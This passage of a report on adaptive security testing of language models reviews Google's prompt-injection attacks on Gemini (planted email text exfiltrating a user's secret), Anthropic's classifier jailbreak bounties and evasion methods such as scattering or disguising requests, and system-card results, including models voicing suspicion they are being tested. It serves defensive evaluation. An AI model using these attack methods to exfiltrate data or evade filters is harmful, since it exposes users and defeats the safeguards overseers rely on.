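There seems to be no 2026 count of how many language-model defense papers would pass such an audit. Tramèr and colleagues' figures on adaptive testing end in 2020 and concern defenses against adversarial examples. The image checklist's 2019 estimate was that only one paper set out to retest existing defenses for every ten that proposed new ones. A lack of public tools probably isn't the main obstacle to testing defenses against jailbreaks, since Xu and colleagues list 34 attacks and mark 28 as having open code. A new count would also have to judge the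 quality of each test, because a paper can include an adaptive test and still be wrong about its defense.

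## How AI developers and outside testers apply adaptive testing

AI developers are better placed than most academics to run adaptive tests on their own systems. They have the weights, know the design of every filter and can pay for computation and skilled attackers. They also decide which results to publish. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published a detailed account of such testing that includes failures.

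### Google's tests of Gemini

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe automated attacks that Google DeepMind runs continuously against past, current and future versions of its Gemini models. In their main scenarios, a user asks Gemini to summarize an email or a calendar invitation in which an attacker has planted text. The attacker wants the model to send out a secret from earlier in the conversation, such as a passport number.

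The attacker may know what the user will ask but doesn't know the secret, so one text has to work in many conversations. Let $x$ be the planted text, $u$ the conversation, $d$ the secret and $M(u,d,x)$ the model's output. A program $A$ returns 1 if the output contains a working function call that sends $d$ to the attacker, and 0 otherwise. The attacker wants the $x$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{u,d}\big[A(M(u,d,x),\,d)\big].$$

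Shi and colleagues approximated this average with invented conversations. They optimized texts on some of these and measured the ASR of each attack's best text on 500 others. They compared three attacks:

- Actor-critic: one model writes a text, Gemini returns the probability of the harmful call, and another model suggests improvements.
- Beam search: a program adds random tokens to a blunt request and keeps those that raise the probability.
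- TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning): a language model writes and revises the text, seeing only Gemini's replies. An agent either makes the call or doesn't, so the researchers scored failed attempts by how many edits would turn the reply into the desired call.

In every scenario, at least one attack succeeded in more than 70% of conversations with an undefended Gemini 2.0, and a highly successful attack text cost the attacker less than $10. The researchers then tested eight defenses, one at a time, against texts optimized on the undefended model and against adaptive texts optimized against the defense itself. The adaptive version did at least as well in 16 of the 24 pairings of attack and defense. In the other eight it did worse, probably because the defense disrupted the feedback that the attack relied on without removing the weakness. A tester should therefore run both versions and judge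 the defense by whichever works better.

For Gemini 2.5, Google trained the model on successful attacks paired with safe replies. The training covered the email tool but not the calendar tool. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) against the model alone, before and after this training.

| Scenario | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email (tool in training) | Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
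| | Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Calendar (tool not in training) | Actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| | Beam search | 98.6% | 0% |
| | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |

Shi and colleagues report that attack success rates fell by about 47% on average, which is the mean drop in percentage points across the six rows. The drop is much smaller for an attacker who can choose the best method. On the calendar tool, the strongest attack's success rate fell only from 100% to 94.6%.

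A static test alone would have made the model look far more robust. On 1,799 stored prompts optimized against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate dropped from 92% to 18%. The static and adaptive results aren't strictly comparable because the stored prompts covered more tools, but Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the adaptive attacks.

Combining the training with a warning not to reveal private information worked best, cutting TAP's success rate on the calendar tool to 6.2%. The warning alone held it to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0. But users sometimes want an assistant to share private information with someone they trust, and the warning discourages that too.

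The tests covered the core model without the other safeguards in Google's products, so the 94.6% success rate is not an estimate of how often the attack would work on a Gemini user. But the attacker in the test could send only one text to each victim, and an attacker who could try several might succeed more often.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two Anthropic filters against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One filter reads the user's input, and the other reads the output as the model writes it and can stop the reply partway through. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

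The filters are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues reason that a non-expert who wants to make a weapon needs reliable help with many steps, so one leaked answer is of little use.

To test a prototype defense against jailbreaks, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programs, and 183 actively took part over two months. Anthropic described the system's architecture to them, gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. For most of the program, participants could revise a submission once after learning which answers had passed.

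Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). Of the 113 reports, nine answered more than six of the ten questions, and none answered all ten. When the researchers required answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, the best participant answered six questions across all their reports.

This was a serious adaptive test, since the attackers knew the design, had money at stake and had weeks to work. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which makes it unusable as a product, so the result is weak evidence of how well a filter that lets normal users work would resist attacks.

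Willison, the programmer who proposed the Dual LLM pattern for agents, was disappointed that the contest's goal was a single universal jailbreak, because a partial one would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues did pay for partial success, and they defend the goal with a rough calculation. If a process has $N$ steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, the chance of getting them all is $0.6^N$, or about 0.6% for ten steps. They call the model illustrative, and it assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. In the contest, however, the hardest question was jailbroken in four reports and the easiest in more than thirty. An attacker could get the hard answers elsewhere, so Willison's objection still has merit.

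The judge also affected the results. The most successful reports mostly reworded a question until it was nearly harmless or elicited very long answers that matched many items on the grading list. When the researchers replayed a sample of the contest's prompts, a model without safety training gave harmful answers to only 16% of them, an ordinary Claude to 14%, and Claude with both filters to 0.5%.

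Sharma and colleagues then built a version that used less computation than the first. Compared with using no filters, it increased refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. In automated tests, synthetic jailbreaks, including some designed to get around filters, succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% with them.

#### The public challenge

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to try to make a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page on the project, 339 people took part and spent roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four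 a total of $55,000.

The results of the two contests are compatible with the same level of robustness, even though they look like a success followed by a failure. If people find a universal jailbreak once per 3,700 hours on average, participants in a 4,720-hour contest would find none about 28% of the time ($e^{-4720/3700}$). The comparison is only rough because the systems, questions and participants also differed.

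Anthropic points out that participants had two advantages over real attackers. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was good enough, while a criminal would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in a product it could investigate suspicious users and update the filters. Both choices make the test stricter and are right for finding out whether the filters alone can stop attacks.

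#### The successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses found in further testing. Attackers could scatter pieces of a request through harmless text, or get the model to write a disguised reply that made sense only alongside the prompt. Anthropic responded with an "exchange" filter that checks the reply together with the prompt. It later added a low-compute first stage that screens all traffic and passes suspicious cases to a stronger filter. In the production version, the first stage is a probe, a simple classifier that takes the base model's internal activity as input.

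Such disguises also make the model less capable. One reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. Cunningham and colleagues worry about this difference because attackers may find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

Testers paid attackers to try to jailbreak four systems, using eight target questions. In the table, a jailbreak counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

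| System | Attack queries | Serious jailbreaks | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange filter | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 | 0.050% |

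The zero for the two-stage system means that no jailbreak gave as much detail as an unguarded model on all eight questions. In the other rows, a jailbreak needed only half that detail to count.

The production version has the lowest rate of serious jailbreaks, but the evidence that it is the most robust is weak. At the exchange filter's rate, 198,000 queries would produce at most one serious jailbreak about 48% of the time, and even at the previous generation's rate they would do so about 12% of the time. These figures treat queries as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because people learn from earlier attempts. The bounty's terms and the guarded model also changed between rounds.

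A footnote reports that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty itself found none. The production version's record also comes from the bounty, where 1,736 hours of attacks produced no universal jailbreak. Even so, the reported hours, queries and successes are much more informative than a single attack success rate.

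### What system cards report

A developer publishes a system card with a new model to describe its tests. Kaur notes that regulators have begun to treat such evaluations as the main evidence for their decisions. Companies' system cards vary in how much they reveal about attacks.

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported that attacks on a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have reached 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, so some scenarios were probably much harder to break than others.

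It is less clear whether the attacks were adaptive. VentureBeat, a technology news site, links the curve to Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which learns from failed attempts. But an Anthropic card from this period has one section on Gray Swan's benchmark and another on adaptive attackers in different settings, so the two were probably separate tests. VentureBeat also describes Anthropic running campaigns of 200 attempts with an attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

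By July 2026, attack success rates had fallen sharply. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces results from a Gray Swan injection benchmark. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded in 2.0% of cases, compared with 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The ranking comes from a test that Anthropic chose to publish, and one benchmark can't show how the models would compare against attackers who adapt to each of them.

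The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded across 129 browser-agent scenarios. By the rule of three, the true success rate for attacks like these could still be as high as 2.3%, so calling the problem solved would require far more evidence.

OpenAI and Google have given less detail. VentureBeat compared the cards for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 and found that OpenAI published benchmark scores without showing how they changed with repeated attempts or differed between kinds of agent. Google described improvements over earlier models but gave no absolute success rates by kind of agent. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5 card reported more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers, but those figures measure effort, not what the testers found.

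Anthropic's recent statements about jailbreaks are harder to interpret than its injection figures. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also reports no evidence of one. In both cases, Anthropic also set its cybersecurity filters to block more than necessary as a safety margin. A reader needs the definition of "critical" and the attackers' budget to judge these statements.

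In the table, "not in summary" means the card's summary or press coverage of it omits the item, although the full card may include it. "Not reported" means VentureBeat found the item missing from the card. VentureBeat's comparison predates GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, so it doesn't cover their cards. The last row is an independent test.

| Model and date | Attack | Adaptive? | Attempts | Result | Outside tester |
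|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Injection | Unclear | 1, 10, 100 | 4.7%, 33.6%, 63.0% within that many attempts | Gray Swan benchmark |
| Gemini 3, November 2025 | Injection | Not in summary | Not reported | Improvement over earlier models | Not in summary |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Injection | Not in summary | Not reported | Benchmark scores | Not in summary |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Injection | Not in summary | 1, 15 | 0.2%, 2.0% within that many attempts | Gray Swan benchmark |
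| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Injection, browser | Not in summary | Not in summary | 0% of 129 scenarios | Not in summary |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Jailbreak | Not in summary | Not in summary | No critical-severity jailbreak found | Not in summary |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Injection | Not in summary | Not in summary | Similar to or better than Opus 5 | Not in summary |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Jailbreak | Not in summary | Not in summary | No critical-severity jailbreak found | Not in summary |
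| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Jailbreak | Not in summary | Not in summary | As robust as Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic | Three groups tested the underlying model |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December 2026 | Injection | Not in summary | 15 attacks | 2.3% | Gray Swan, at its own expense |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and that Fable, the public version, has the stricter ones. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2's filters blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1's, while Anthropic says they are equally robust. Both can be true if the filters have become better at recognizing harmless requests. To check, a tester would have to attack both Fable versions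 adaptively with the same budget.

Help Net Security also reports that both 5.2 models were more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested. Low attack success rates against the model itself are therefore weaker evidence of its robustness, although this is less of a problem for separate filters.

### What outside testers could see

Outsiders have tested Anthropic's jailbreak filters, but mostly without publishing separate results. Anthropic thanks Gray Swan, Haize Labs and the British institute now called the AI Security Institute for attacking prototypes of the first version. Cunningham and colleagues thank the same institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organization FAR.AI for attacking versions of the successor. The acknowledgments don't include the hours spent, the findings or the level of access. The British institute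 has published principles for testing safeguards, and CAISI has published lessons from a public contest, but neither document includes a success rate for attacks on these filters.

Outside testing of a model doesn't necessarily test its safeguards. Help Net Security reports that the AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model underlying Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. According to the previous version's system card, METR's work on that version supported Anthropic's assessment of how well the model could do AI research. That work is valuable, but it doesn't show how well Fable's filters would withstand a determined jailbreaker.

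Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker comes closer to an independent check. In December 2026, UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, relaying a TechCrunch report, gave results for injections across 15 attacks, ranging from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan says that it pays for these public tests itself and controls the conclusions. It isn't disinterested, because it also sells security testing to AI developers and designed a set of safety tests with Nvidia. However, Nvidia's poor result suggests that the partnership didn't earn it a good score.

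Academic teams have usually published the most, despite having the least access. They typically attack commercial models through the interface customers use, without the weights or a description of the filters. Their papers often give the budget and the judge, and sometimes the code, so others can check the work. Nasr and colleagues are an exception in that some of them worked for developers.

### Obstacles to independent testing

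An outsider often can't tell exactly what they are testing. Chouldechova and colleagues write a system's reply to a prompt $P$ as

$$R=L(P;\phi),$$

where $\phi$ stands for settings such as the developer's hidden instructions and the randomness of the output. On a commercial service, $\phi$ can change without notice, and so can $L$. If an attack succeeds 20% of the time in March and 5% in June, the cause could be a better model, a new filter or a different setting. A failed replication then doesn't show that the original result was wrong.

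Undisclosed filters can also mislead testers. When Fable's filters block a request about cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic answers with a different model, Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, according to Help Net Security. A tester who overlooked the switch would attribute that model's reply to Fable. Developers sometimes test without safeguards. Google's Gemini study left out product safeguards, and so did the agent tests in Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5. These tests isolate the model's own robustness, but an outsider can measure only the model and its safeguards together.

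Outside testers also need permission. Providers' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and monitoring can catch researchers as well as criminals, as when OpenAI suspended the IHO team's account. A bounty program avoids this problem, but the developer then sets the questions, the definition of success and the rules for disclosure.

The developer also usually decides what the public learns. Kumari observes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies. Selective publication can mislead even if every figure is accurate. If a company tests five kinds of agent and publishes only the three best results, readers can't estimate the worst case.

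Developers withhold details mainly for security. Sharma and colleagues say they omitted parts of their method to protect the system. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the scope of its redactions. Security is a sound reason to withhold working jailbreaks and unfixed weaknesses. It is a weaker reason to withhold the general design, because Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure even when attackers know how it works, and Anthropic itself described the design to the hundreds of people in its bounty.

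An attacker gains little from learning how many hours testers spent, how many attempts they made, whether they adapted their attacks, or how many attacks succeeded. Cunningham and colleagues published nearly all of this for four versions of their filters, along with the jailbreaks that worked on the earlier versions.
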